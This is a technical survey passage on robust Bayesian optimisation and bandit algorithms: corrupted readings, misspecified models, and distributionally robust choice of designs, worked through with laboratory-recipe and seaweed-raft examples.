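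The simplest version fixes the centre at zero and makes the plateau wide enough for any plausible true yield plus noise. The adversary can't move the plateau, so correct readings stay on it with high probability. For the squared exponential kernel, the regret is of order T_c²·√T, up to logarithms. The regret grows more slowly than T as long as T_c grows more slowly than T^(1/4). For 100 tests, T^(1/4) is about 3, and for a million it is about 32. With ten false readings in a million tests, the bound is about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

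A fixed centre makes poor use of what the laboratory has learnt. If a recipe has consistently yielded 0.7, a reading of 0.1 is suspicious, but it may still lie on a plateau designed to cover every recipe. Centring the plateau on the current prediction would make better use of this knowledge, but the adversary could then use false readings to move the prediction, and the learner would start to discount correct readings.

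Ezzerg and colleagues use two models to limit this risk. An anchor model keeps the fixed centre. A second model chooses the tests and uses the anchor's predictions as its centre. The second model's plateau must be wide enough to allow for errors in the anchor. This weakens the guarantee, which now requires T_c to grow more slowly than T^(1/7), which is about 7 for a million tests.

Much of this caution comes from the safety factor Ψ. If the learner could calculate the standard deviation from correct readings alone, the exponents would rise from 1/4 to 1/2 for the fixed centre and from 1/7 to 1/3 for the adaptive one. The exponents are lower for rougher functions, falling to 1/7 and 1/14 for a function of bounded RKHS norm under a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 in two dimensions. There is no guarantee if ν is at most d/2, where d is the number of dimensions.

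On clean data, both versions have the same order of regret as GP-UCB. If every reading lies on the plateau, every weight is 1 and the robust GP is an ordinary GP. But the learner needs T_c as an input, and the proof of the regret result sets it to zero, so the result doesn't cover a learner that prepares for corruption and encounters none. A laboratory that allows for ten false readings and receives none still uses wider bounds and explores more than GP-UCB would.

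### Outliers in practice

The experiments compare the two versions with GP-UCB and two established ways of handling outliers. One replaces the Gaussian process with a Student-t process, which treats extreme values as more likely. The other, which Ezzerg and colleagues call DiagnosticsGP, comes from Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2018). It fits a GP with Student-t noise, discards the readings that are very unlikely under this model, and fits an ordinary GP to the rest. The discarding step is like a plateau weight that drops straight to zero at the edge. Neither outlier method has a known regret bound for this kind of corruption.

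The first test used the Forrester function, a standard one-dimensional problem. On clean data, both robust versions had almost the same regret as GP-UCB, and slightly less than the Student-t process and DiagnosticsGP. In the corrupted runs, an adversary that knew where the optimum was reported low values near it and high values far from it. The adversary started as early as possible and gave a number of false readings of order T^(1/3). GP-UCB had the highest regret. The adaptive version and DiagnosticsGP both did well, and DiagnosticsGP sometimes did better of the two in runs with extremely large errors. Discarding a reading completely helps when the reading is false, but the learner loses more when it is correct.

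The second test tuned the learning rate and weight decay of an image classifier over 140 steps. The adversary simulated crashes by reporting an accuracy of −2, which would happen about five times per run if the frequency was exactly T^(1/3). GP-UCB avoided good settings near a crash, while the robust versions and DiagnosticsGP ignored the crashes. An engineer would often know that a machine had crashed and could leave out the result, so the test is more relevant to failures that nobody notices.

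In the third test, the methods tuned 36 parameters of a controller for a simulated lunar lander, with occasional false rewards of −1,000. No method had settled on a good controller after 300 steps. The robust versions still had lower regret than GP-UCB, but the Student-t process and DiagnosticsGP did worse than GP-UCB. Ezzerg and colleagues suspect that DiagnosticsGP discarded many correct readings, because ordinary readings can look unusual in so many dimensions.

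The robust versions in these tests differ from the ones in the theorems. They estimated T_c by counting the readings outside the plateau, though setting it to zero also worked well. They used the observed standard deviation without the safety factor. One rule for choosing L sets it so that 95% of the readings lie within L of the median, which leaves some readings outside the plateau even when all are correct. The results therefore support the weighting method more than the regret bounds. Each test had only ten runs per method. The weights would also treat a real but unexpected dip in the reward function the same way as a false reading.

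### Reward functions that change every round

In all these methods, the true reward function stays fixed. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits* (Iwazaki, 2026) lets an adversary choose a new function with bounded RKHS norm in every round. The adversary can respond to the learner's past choices but not to the current one.

The algorithm extends EXP3. Each reward updates the estimates for all actions through the kernel, and the learner adds a bonus to actions whose estimates are uncertain. It also reserves a share of its choices for a set of actions that reduces posterior variance across the whole domain. The algorithm's expected regret is of order √(Tγ_T), up to logarithmic factors, and Iwazaki proves matching lower bounds for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν above 1. Ignoring constants, the regret bound for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5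 in two dimensions is about 7,200 over a million rounds, compared with about 250,000 for an earlier algorithm by Takemori and Sato.

Iwazaki treats corrupted rewards as a separate problem, but the paper's result also covers one kind of corruption. If a weak adversary adds a smooth function to the true reward function in each round, and the sum stays within the norm bound, the learner faces an ordinary adversarial problem. Its regret on observed rewards is then of order √(Tγ_T), and converting this to clean regret adds at most 2C∞. The corruption is not multiplied by γ_T, and the learner does not need to know the corruption budget. However, the theorem assumes that readings have no random noise, and its smoothness condition excludes a single misread flask.

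The basic algorithm is also slow, because the computation per round grows with the cube of the number of actions. Running it for a million rounds on a continuous two-dimensional range requires a grid of about a million points, and therefore roughly 10¹⁸ operations per round. Iwazaki gives a faster version that approximates the kernel and has the same order of regret. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, it needs a few billion operations per round.

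## When the assumed model is wrong

Discounting surprising readings can make matters worse if the laboratory has assumed the wrong kind of function. The misspecification level ε measures how wrong the assumption is. It is the largest error, over all actions a, of the function g in the model class that comes closest to the true mean reward f:

ε = min over g of maxₐ |f(a) − g(a)|

Suppose the yield is 0.3 + 0.8x − 0.5x², where x is the amount of sugar on a scale from 0 to 1, and the laboratory fits a straight line. The closest line is 0.3625 + 0.3x, which is wrong by at most 0.0625, so ε is 0.0625. The line slopes upwards, so the laboratory picks the recipe with the most sugar, x = 1, which yields 0.60. The best recipe has x = 0.8 and yields 0.62. The laboratory loses 0.02 units per test, or 20,000 over a million tests.

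Misspecification resembles corruption of every test. The laboratory could treat the line as the truth and imagine that an adversary adds f(a) − g(a) to every reading of recipe a. Over T tests, both C and C∞ are then at most εT, or 62,500 in this example. However, this adversary has to make the same change every time the laboratory tests a given recipe. The altered reading is also the real yield, so regret is computed from f, and using g instead changes it by at most 2εT.

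### One badly modelled recipe

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, show that a linear learner can fail even if its model is wrong about only one action. For any algorithm whose regret is of order d√T, the best possible rate, on every truly linear problem, they construct a problem in which one action does not fit the linear model and regret grows in proportion to T.

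Suppose there are two ingredients, a million tests and 1,000 recipes, and nearly all the recipes are worse than the best by at least 0.5. Ignoring constants, regret of d√T allows at most 2,000/0.5 = 4,000 tests of the bad recipes, so at least one of them gets only about four tests on average. Suppose this recipe is actually the best, contrary to the linear pattern. Four noisy readings can look like those of a poor recipe, so there is a fixed chance that the algorithm behaves as before and almost never uses it. A longer run doesn't help, because the construction uses about √T recipes, so at least one bad recipe still gets only a few tests.

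A laboratory could avoid this by ignoring the ingredients and running UCB with each recipe treated as a separate arm. For N recipes, UCB's regret would be of order √(NT), about 31,600 here, compared with 2,000 for a linear algorithm on a linear problem.

OFUL, a standard linear UCB algorithm, can fail with only two actions if the model is wrong about both. Suppose one recipe contains one unit of an additive and loses £1.00 per batch, while another contains two units and loses £0.50. The model assumes that profit is proportional to the additive. Because both recipes lose money, OFUL estimates a negative slope, which makes the recipe with less additive look better. OFUL settles on this worse recipe because each further loss keeps the estimated slope negative.

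Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm first tests for linearity. It samples d + 1 actions, checks whether a linear fit to some of them predicts the rest, and then commits to either OFUL or ordinary UCB. This works if the model is wrong about most actions, because almost any sample will then reveal the problem, but it usually misses a single exception. With 20 ingredients and 1,000 recipes, the 21 sampled recipes would include the exceptional one only about 2% of the time.

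### Why a small error can grow by a factor of √d

If a model is wrong by ε everywhere, the loss per test can be much larger than ε. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) credits Du and colleagues (2020) with the first proof that this loss can be of order ε√d, and Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) with a stronger version and a matching upper bound.

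In the proof, one good action is hidden among many that are nearly perpendicular to each other. A d-dimensional space has only d exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. We can choose N unit vectors so that the inner product of any two different vectors lies between −q and q, where q = √(8 log N/(d − 1)).

Let each vector be an action, choose one of them secretly as the good action a*, and set θ = Δa*. The linear model then predicts a reward of Δ for a* and something between −qΔ and qΔ for every other action. Let the true reward be Δ for a* and exactly zero for the rest. The linear model is wrong by at most ε = qΔ, but readings of the other actions are zero whichever action is a*, so they contain no hint about where to look. The learner has to try the actions one by one, and loses Δ on each failure. In terms of ε, this loss is

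Δ = ε/q = ε√((d − 1)/(8 log N))

With two million actions and a million tests, the learner has at least a 50% chance of never finding a*. The table compares the loss per test in this case with ε√d, for ε = 0.01.

| Dimensions | ε√d | Loss per failed test with two million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.029 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.093 |

In 100 dimensions, the loss under the usual summary would be 0.1 per test, or 100,000 over the run. But in this construction, the constant and the logarithm reduce the loss to slightly less than ε, so √d is only a guide to how the loss scales.

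The number of actions can grow exponentially with d while the loss stays at a fixed multiple of ε. A loss of 2ε requires q = ½, which allows about e^((d−1)/32) actions. In 1,000 dimensions, that is more than 10¹³, far too many to search.

### Matching the lower bound

Linear UCB can achieve the same rate if the learner knows ε and widens its allowance. Misspecification changes each reading by at most ε, so after n readings the squared errors sum to at most ε²n, and the prediction for action b shifts by at most ε√n·u(b), where u(b) is the uncertainty about b. The bound for a corruption budget of C = εn is larger, at εn·u(b), because an adversary could concentrate the whole budget on the most influential readings.

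An allowance of order (√d + ε√T)·u(b) therefore covers both noise and misspecification. Over the run, the uncertainties of the chosen actions add up to at most order √(dT), which gives

regret ≤ order of d√T + ε√d·T

For d = 100, ε = 0.01 and a million tests, each term is 100,000. With 100 million tests, the first term is one million and the second is ten million. Treating the error as strong corruption would give a much weaker result. The uncertainty-weighted method of He and colleagues has a corruption term of dC. With C = εT, this term is dεT, which is one million for a million tests.

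For a fixed list of actions, Lattimore and colleagues use phased elimination with an optimal design, which reduces the first term to order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. The design limits the shift in any prediction to ε√d, by the same averaging argument that produces the √d·C∞ term for randomised phased elimination.

Foster and colleagues (2020) achieved a regret bound of d√T + ε√d·T for changing contexts without knowing ε. According to Liu and colleagues, ε in this bound is the root mean square error over rounds rather than the largest error in any round. This helps when the model fails only in unusual conditions. If the model is wrong by 0.1 on 1% of mornings and correct on the rest, the root mean square error is 0.01.

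Takemura and colleagues (2021) later showed that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, has a similar guarantee and doesn't need ε either. SupLinUCB keeps a separate regression for each level of precision. If an action's uncertainty at level ℓ is above 2^(−ℓ), the algorithm plays that action and stores the reading at that level. Otherwise it drops actions with clearly lower scores and moves to the next level. Level ℓ can't collect more than about d·4^ℓ readings, because by then no action's uncertainty is above 2^(−ℓ). Misspecification can therefore shift the predictions used for elimination by at most about ε√(d·4^ℓ)·2^(−ℓ) = ε√d, however long the run lasts.

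Using a richer model doesn't always help, because extra features reduce ε but increase d. Maran and Szepesvári consider polynomials with more and more terms. If ε falls only as 1/√d, then neither ε√d nor the bound on the loss per test approaches zero. They give 1 − √x on the interval from 0 to 1 as an example, but the error of the best polynomial for this function actually falls as 1/d, because substituting x = t² turns √x into |t|. The error is of order 1/√d for a function with a sharp peak in the middle of the range, such as 1 − √|x − ½|. A learner that tests a fine grid of points would do well on that function, so any lasting loss would come from the polynomial model. It is not known whether every algorithm with this kind of guarantee has such a problem.

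### When the best action stands out

The hidden-action argument works only if the best action beats the others by at most about ε√d. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove that the term proportional to T disappears if the smallest gap Δ is larger than this by a logarithmic factor. Their algorithm, DS-OFUL, is linear UCB except that it adds a reading to its regression only if the uncertainty about the chosen action was at least a threshold Γ, set to about Δ/√d.

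Ignoring readings of familiar actions stops the error due to misspecification from accumulating. The regression collects at most about d/Γ² readings, after which no action is uncertain enough to qualify. Whenever the algorithm skips a reading, the uncertainty u is below Γ, so the error due to misspecification is at most about ε√(d/Γ²)·Γ = ε√d. The error due to noise is about √d·Γ. If the two errors add up to less than Δ, the chosen action must be the best one, because every other action is worse by at least Δ. All the regret therefore comes from the rounds the algorithm records, and it adds up to order d²/Δ.

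With high probability, this total doesn't grow with T. For d = 100 and Δ = 0.2, it is about 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret averaged over all runs still grows as log T, because the learner has to make failures rarer in longer runs. DS-OFUL needs to know Δ, but Zhang and colleagues show that SupLinUCB achieves the same order without it.

The constants make the theorem much more restrictive than the rough condition ε√d < Δ. For d = 100, Δ = 0.2 and a noise level of 0.1, the rough condition allows ε up to 0.02, but the published condition requires ε to be below about 0.00005.

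Zhang and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a synthetic problem with 100 actions in 16 dimensions, ε = 0.02 and a smallest gap of about 0.18. Here ε√d is 0.08, less than half the gap. The table gives averages over eight runs of 10,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OFUL | 405 | 4.9 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.08 | 412 | 22 |
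| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |
| Linear UCB with a correction for ε (Lattimore and colleagues) | 433 | 1.8 |
| Linearity test (Ghosh and colleagues) | 832 | 43 |

DS-OFUL did best when its threshold Γ was close to Δ/√d, but a slightly larger threshold removed the advantage. With the largest threshold, its regret rose to about 1,790. OFUL did fairly well without any protection. The corrected version of linear UCB took over seven hours, while OFUL took 15 seconds, because the corrected version recalculates the effect of every past reading in each round.

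A second experiment asked the algorithms to pick the cat from a pair of images, one of a cat and one of a dog, using 512 features from a neural network. The researchers kept only images whose labels a linear model could predict to within ε, so a smaller ε gave data better suited to the method. With ε = 0.01, 15% of the 25,000 images remained, and DS-OFUL eventually outperformed OFUL. With ε = 0.5, 83% remained, and DS-OFUL did not do as well as it had with smaller ε under any choice of Γ.

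### Errors that shrink near the best action

A single ε treats every action alike, although a laboratory needs an accurate model mainly for its best recipes. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, instead let the error at each action be proportional to how bad the action is:

|f(a) − aᵀθ| ≤ ρ·(f* − f(a))

Here f* is the best mean reward and ρ is a constant below 1. Suppose the best recipe yields 0.70 and ρ is 0.2. For a recipe that yields 0.20, the model can predict anything from 0.10 to 0.30. For one that yields 0.65, the prediction has to be within 0.01, and for the best recipe it has to be exact. The linear model and the true function therefore have the same best action.

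Under this condition, ordinary linear UCB keeps regret of order √T. If r is the true loss in a round, the linear model's loss for the same action differs from r by at most ρr, so r is at most the model's loss divided by 1 − ρ. The readings also become more accurate as the learner improves, because it plays fewer of the actions that the model describes badly.

The proof requires ρ to be less than about 1/(8d√log T), which is about 0.001 for 20 ingredients when T is a trillion. Liu, Yin and Wang argue that this requirement is mild because 1/√log T is still 0.19 at that T, but their figure leaves out the factor 8d, which is 160 here. They conjecture that another algorithm could handle any ρ below 1.

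Liu and colleagues found a way to use any algorithm that withstands strong corruption. Let R be the regret on the true rewards. The error in each reading is at most ρ times the loss in that round, so the total corruption C is at most ρR. Suppose the algorithm's regret, measured by the linear model, is at most c₁√T + c₂C. Switching to the true rewards adds at most C, so

R ≤ c₁√T + (c₂ + 1)ρR

If (c₂ + 1)ρ is at most ½, the last term is at most half of R, so R is at most 2c₁√T. This works because the corruption that causes regret is also limited by the regret.

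The algorithm needs a corruption budget as an input, but the learner doesn't know the corruption C. The learner can set the budget to c₁√T/c₂. As long as C stays within this budget, regret is at most 2c₁√T plus the budget. C is at most ρ times that regret bound, which is no more than the budget if ρ is at most both ½ and 1/(4c₂). Under these conditions the corruption can't exceed the budget, and the learner doesn't need to know ρ to set it.

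For randomised phased elimination, c₂ is about d log T, so ρ must be below about 0.0009 for 20 ingredients and a million tests. Liu and colleagues give a specialised algorithm that allows ρ of order 1/√d, or about 0.22 ignoring constants. No algorithm can tolerate a larger ρ, up to logarithmic factors, which disproves the conjecture. The reason is the problem with nearly perpendicular actions, where the model is exact for the hidden action and every other action has a gap of Δ and an error of at most qΔ. That problem satisfies the condition with ρ = q, which is of order √(log N/d), yet the learner can't find the best action without searching.

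The reduction also works for Markov decision processes. It needs the linear model to be accurate only for policies that perform well, with ρ of order 1/(dH) for tasks of H steps. Liu and colleagues believe this is the first result for gap-dependent errors in that setting.

### Gaussian processes and local fits

For a GP, ε is the distance from the true function to the nearest function whose RKHS norm is within the assumed limit. Bogunovic and Krause (2021) handle this by widening GP-UCB's confidence bounds. After t readings, errors of at most ε can shift a prediction by at most ε√(t/λ) posterior standard deviations. Adding this amount to the allowance gives regret of order

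γ_T√T + ε√γ_T·T

where √γ_T takes the place of √d. Bogunovic and Krause also prove that a loss of order εT is unavoidable. In general, the factor √γ_T is unavoidable too, because a GP with a linear kernel is a linear bandit and the hidden-action problem applies.

Under common kernels for smooth functions, unlike in that example, points far apart have almost unrelated values and predictions depend mainly on nearby readings. Maran and Szepesvári use this to reduce the regret to order √(Tγ_T) + εT, up to logarithms. They adapt an algorithm by Janz and colleagues (2020) that divides the domain into regions and fits a separate GP to the readings in each. In every round, the learner tests the point with the highest upper confidence bound across all regions.

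A region splits in half along every dimension once it has enough readings. For a Matérn kernel, a region with sides of length h needs h^(−2ν) readings. With ν = 2.5, that is 32 readings for sides of ½, 1,024 for sides of ¼, and 32,768 for sides of ⅛.

This rule keeps the information gain within each region at a power of log T, because the function varies little over a small region and a limited number of readings there can add only a little information about it. Misspecification therefore adds about εN to the regret from a region with N readings, instead of εN√γ_T. Summed over all regions, this contribution is about εT. There are at most about γ_T regions, and the noise in their separate fits accounts for the √(Tγ_T) term.

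The table gives both bounds for ε = 0.01 and a million tests in two dimensions, without constants or logarithms. In each cell, the first number is the regret without misspecification and the second is the regret that misspecification adds.

| Kernel | γ_T | Bogunovic and Krause | Maran and Szepesvári |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 2.5 | 52 | 52,000 + 72,000 | 7,200 + 10,000 |
| Matérn, ν = 0.5 | 10,000 | 10 million + 1 million | 100,000 + 10,000 |

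The omitted logarithms are large enough to matter. Maran and Szepesvári's proof multiplies εT by (log T)^(3/2), which is about 51 for a million tests. The factor the proof removes, √γ_T, is only 7.2 for the smoother kernel, though the older bound also omits logarithms. The improvement is clearer for rough functions and long runs.

Their theorem also assumes that, on small regions, the kernel's eigenvalues shrink as a power of the region's size and its eigenfunctions stay bounded. The eigenfunctions are basis functions whose products, weighted by the eigenvalues, sum to the kernel. Matérn kernels satisfy both conditions. The learner has to supply ε and an upper bound on the RKHS norm. The paper has no experiments.

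Maran and Szepesvári also study a laboratory that can't choose its tests and has to use existing readings at randomly drawn points to pick a recipe. The factor multiplying ε is then the Lebesgue constant, the most that the fitting procedure can magnify a bounded error. In general, it can be as large as the square root of the kernel's effective dimension. For periodic Matérn kernels in one dimension, it grows only logarithmically as the amount of smoothing decreases. This logarithmic result doesn't automatically apply to an ordinary Matérn kernel on an interval, but a periodic copy with a long enough period is almost identical to that kernel over the range of the data.

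### Choosing the wrong smoothness or scale

A laboratory that uses a Matérn kernel has to choose its smoothness ν. If the kernel is too rough, the true function still has a finite RKHS norm, so the usual guarantee for GP-UCB holds, but the learner explores more than it needs to. If the kernel is too smooth, the true function may have an infinite norm, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The misspecification bound gives some protection in the second case. Suppose the true function has smoothness ν₀, less than the kernel's ν. Averaging the function over distances of about h gives a smoother function that the kernel can represent. By standard approximation results, this changes the function by order h^(ν₀), which becomes ε, while the norm grows as h^(−(ν−ν₀)). A smaller h reduces the misspecification but increases the norm, and Maran and Szepesvári's bound grows with both. The best compromise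 in d dimensions gives regret of order

T^(1 − ν₀/(d + 2ν))

For two dimensions and a million tests, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is as follows.

| True smoothness | Kernel with ν = 0.5 | Kernel with ν = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 373,000 |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 7,200 |

Choosing a kernel that is too smooth raises the bound by a factor of about 4, and choosing one that is too rough raises it by a factor of about 14. But the figure for the smooth kernel, 373,000, assumes suitable values of ε and the norm, which the laboratory could work out only if it knew the true smoothness, ν₀. The figure for the rough kernel does not require knowing ν₀.

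Other methods try to adapt to the data. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Finite-Library Input-Warped Kernels* (Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges, 2026) cites work by Liu and Singh (2023) that adapts to an unknown smoothness but incurs some extra regret. The 2026 paper's own method addresses a different mistake, in which the kernel measures distance on the wrong scale. When an engineer tunes a neural network, changing the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 may matter as much as changing it from 0.01 to 0.1, but a standard kernel treats the first two values as almost the same point.

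Stretching the input range where the function changes quickly, as a logarithmic scale does, can correct this. Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges give the learner a fixed library of N smooth transformations, or warps, and fit a GP to the same readings under each one. In every round, the learner chooses a warp by any rule based on past data, then tests the point with the highest upper confidence bound under that warp.

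The usual proof for GP-UCB doesn't cover a kernel that changes with the data, because it tracks how much each reading reduces uncertainty under a single kernel. Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges make the confidence bounds hold for all N models at once and add up the uncertainty under each. This multiplies the regret bound by a factor of about √N, which is 10 for a library of 100 warps. The factor can be smaller if the learner soon settles on a few warps.

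The guarantee assumes that the true function has a bounded norm under every warp in the library, so GP-UCB with any one of those warps would also have a guarantee, without the factor √N. The theorem therefore shows that the learner can change scales without losing its guarantee, but the evidence that doing so helps comes from experiments. The method beat GP-UCB run on the original scale when that scale was wrong. In tuning an image classifier, it recovered much of the benefit of setting a logarithmic scale by hand. On some problems in the controlled tests, a fixed scale did better.

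## Choosing designs that hold up under shifted contexts and perturbed inputs

A laboratory can have accurate readings and a good model and still recommend a recipe that does poorly in the factory. Suppose recipe A yields 0.70 if a technician weighs the sugar exactly, but loses 0.15 for each gram of error in either direction. Recipe B yields 0.64 and loses only 0.03 per gram. GP-UCB would settle on A. A factory whose scales can be off by up to a gram might get only 0.55 from A, but would get at least 0.61 from B.

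StableOpt, which Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for the recipe whose worst neighbour is best. The user sets a radius r for the largest possible error, and the goal is

max over x of min over |δ| ≤ r of f(x + δ)

The answer is recipe B when r is 1 gram and recipe A when r is below 0.5 grams. The two recipes tie at 0.5 grams, where both guarantee 0.625.

Since f is unknown, StableOpt scores each recipe by the lowest upper confidence bound among its neighbours and picks the recipe with the highest score. Suppose the laboratory then tests the neighbour with the lowest lower confidence bound. The upper bound at that point is at least the recipe's score, which is at least the best guarantee of any recipe. The lower bound there is no higher than the chosen recipe's guarantee. The chosen recipe's guarantee therefore falls short of the best by at most the width of the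 confidence interval at the tested point, and these widths add up as they do for GP-UCB. Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020) also note in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization* that the regret rate is similar to GP-UCB's.

### Planning for a range of probabilities

The same rule can guard against conditions, or contexts, the user doesn't control, such as the weather. StableOpt then scores each design by its lowest upper confidence bound over a set of possible contexts. The score doesn't depend on how likely each context is.

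Suppose a company is choosing between two rafts for growing seaweed. Raft A yields 10 tonnes in a calm week and 2 in a stormy one, while raft B yields 7 and 6. If q is the probability that a week is stormy, A averages 10 − 8q tonnes a week and B averages 7 − q. Last year's records put q at 0.2, which favours A by 8.4 to 6.8. A worst-case comparison looks only at stormy weeks, so it favours B by 6 to 2 even if storms come once in a century. If the company instead assumes that q could rise to 0.5 at most and compares the rafts at that value, B wins by 6.5 to 6. The average yields are equal at q = 3/7.

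Distributionally robust optimisation covers the cases between the average and the worst case. It starts from a reference distribution, such as last year's frequencies, and an ambiguity set U that contains every distribution within a distance ρ of it. The goal is to find

max over x of min over Q in U of E_Q[f(x, c)]

where E_Q is the average when the context c follows the distribution Q. A radius ρ of zero gives the ordinary average, and a large enough radius gives the worst case.

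Robust regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between the best worst-case average any design can achieve and the chosen design's worst-case average. If q can be as high as 0.5, using raft A adds 0.5 tonnes to robust regret every week, whatever the weather. Using B adds nothing, although B yields 1.6 tonnes less than A if q stays at 0.2. A learner with no robust regret can therefore do much worse than the best design for the weather that actually occurs.

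### Sets defined by a kernel distance

Kirschner and colleagues measure the distance between distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel states how similar any two contexts are. If w and w′ list the probabilities of n contexts under two distributions, and M holds the similarities, the distance is

√((w − w′)ᵀM(w − w′))

Moving probability between similar contexts changes this distance less than moving it between different ones. If the company gives calm and stormy weeks a similarity of 0.5, where 1 means identical, the distance equals the change in the storm probability q. A radius of 0.3 around q = 0.2 then allows any q up to 0.5.

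The algorithm, DRBO, fits one GP to designs and contexts together. In each round it calculates an upper confidence bound for every design in every context. For each design, it then finds the weights in the ambiguity set that minimise the weighted average of these bounds, and it chooses the design whose minimum is highest. Finding the weights is a convex problem with one variable per context, which standard software can solve.

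Suppose the company has rarely used raft A in a storm, so its upper bounds for A are 10.2 tonnes in calm weather and 9 in a storm. Its bounds for B are 7.2 and 6.3. The worst weights put q at 0.5 for both rafts, so A scores 9.6 and B scores 6.75, and the company uses A. After a few storms, its upper bound for A in a storm falls to 2.5. This lowers A's score to 6.35, and the company switches to B.

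For a fixed radius, Kirschner and colleagues prove a robust regret bound of order

β_T√(Tγ_T) + B′ρT

where B′ limits how much a shift in the contexts can change a design's average reward. The first term is GP-UCB's usual regret. The second arises because the learner observes contexts from the true distribution but has to judge designs by the worst one. Each of these can be a distance ρ from the reference, so they can be up to 2ρ apart.

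Kirschner and colleagues consider the second term unavoidable without further assumptions. Suppose it never storms during the trials, which a radius of 0.3 allows. The company can't tell whether A yields 2 tonnes in a storm or 9. B is the robust choice by 0.5 tonnes if A yields 2, and A is the robust choice by 3 tonnes if it yields 9. The readings are the same in both cases, so any learner's robust regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of them. But the size of the term in the bound is pessimistic. For the two rafts B′ is about 10.6, so the term, with its constant of 2, allows a regret of 6.3 tonnes a week, although choosing the wrong raft loses only 0.5.

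A learner that can choose the context avoids the problem. Kirschner and colleagues give the example of tuning a building's heating controller in a simulator, where an engineer can choose any weather conditions. The algorithm picks a design as before, then tests it in the context where the design's yield is most uncertain. The ρT term disappears, and robust regret is of the same order as GP-UCB's regret.

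The term also shrinks if the true distribution stays fixed and the learner uses the observed frequencies as its reference. After t observations, the kernel distance between the true distribution and the observed frequencies is at most (2 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√t with probability at least 1 − δ. If ρ is set to this bound, the radii sum to order √T. The bound is cautious for a simple case like the rafts. With δ at 0.05 and storms in a fifth of the weeks, the radius takes about 380 weeks to fall below the switching point of 0.23, whereas a standard confidence interval for a single frequency would be narrow enough after about 12.

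In their first test, Kirschner and colleagues set the radius to the exact distance between the reference and true distributions. They used a function where the average, worst-case and distributionally robust solutions all differed. Robust regret grew linearly for both StableOpt and a version of GP-UCB that maximised the average under the reference distribution.

A second test used hourly wind-power records from 2013 and 2014. Each hour, the learner promised to deliver an amount of energy. It earned 1 per unit delivered as promised and 0.1 per unit of surplus, and paid 5 per unit of shortfall. If the distribution were known, the best promise at these prices would be an amount that the wind power exceeds about 85% of the time. The reference distribution came from the previous 48 hours, which may not resemble the next hour. Over the year, the reference-average learner's robust regret grew linearly,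 and StableOpt was too cautious to do well on either revenue or robust regret. DRBO had almost no robust regret, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the reward formula was known and DRBO solved for the robust choice almost directly.

### Penalties instead of an inner problem

DRBO has to solve a convex problem for every design in every round, and the problem grows with the number of contexts. Husain, Nguyen and van den Hengel (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with φ-divergences*, avoid this by using a φ-divergence to measure the distance between context distributions. A φ-divergence averages a convex function φ of the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to each context. Because φ(1) = 0, identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

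For any such φ, the robust goal becomes a single maximisation over the design x and two extra numbers, λ ≥ 0 and b:

b − λρ − λE_P[φ*((b − f(x, c))/λ)]

Here P is the reference distribution, and φ* is the convex conjugate of φ, which has a simple formula for common choices of φ. The number λ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, and b ensures that the probabilities add up to 1. These are the only two extra numbers, however many contexts there are.

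For two common divergences, even these numbers are unnecessary. With the χ²-divergence, φ(u) = (u − 1)², and the worst-case average is the reference average minus √ρ times the standard deviation of the yield across contexts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in the average is at most the size of the change in probabilities, √ρ, times this standard deviation. With total variation, φ(u) = |u − 1|, and the worst-case average is the reference average minus ρ/2 times the difference in yield between the best and worst contexts, because the adversary moves a share ρ/2 of the probability from the best context to the worst.

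For the rafts, raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a χ²-divergence of 0.5625, whose square root is 0.75. The standard deviation of the yield is 3.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so the penalties are 0.75 × 3.2 = 2.4 and 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Subtracting these from the mean yields of 8.4 and 6.8 gives 6.0 and 6.5, as before.

Husain and colleagues state both formulas for every radius, but the formulas hold only when the radius is small enough, because the derivations allow negative probabilities. With a χ² radius of 9, the formula gives raft A a worst-case average of −1.2 tonnes, although A never yields less than 2. Total variation has the same problem if the best context has less than ρ/2 of the reference probability, which happens even at a small radius when there are many contexts. In these cases the formulas exaggerate the risk and may favour a design that varies little over a better one.

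In experiments with 30 repetitions, Husain and colleagues found that their method was about five times faster than DRBO on a five-dimensional problem and ten times faster on a six-dimensional one. It also had lower robust regret on standard test functions, but they defined robust regret using φ-divergence sets, while DRBO was designed for a different set of distributions. They also had to write their own version of DRBO. Radius values of 0.5 and 1 worked best on functions whose robust and average solutions differed, and values near zero worked best when the solutions coincided.

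A χ² set can only change the probabilities of contexts that the reference distribution already includes, so if last year's records contain no storms, no radius will add one. A Wasserstein set can include new contexts. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total of probability times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other, so a distribution with slightly stronger winds is close to one built from records of moderate winds.

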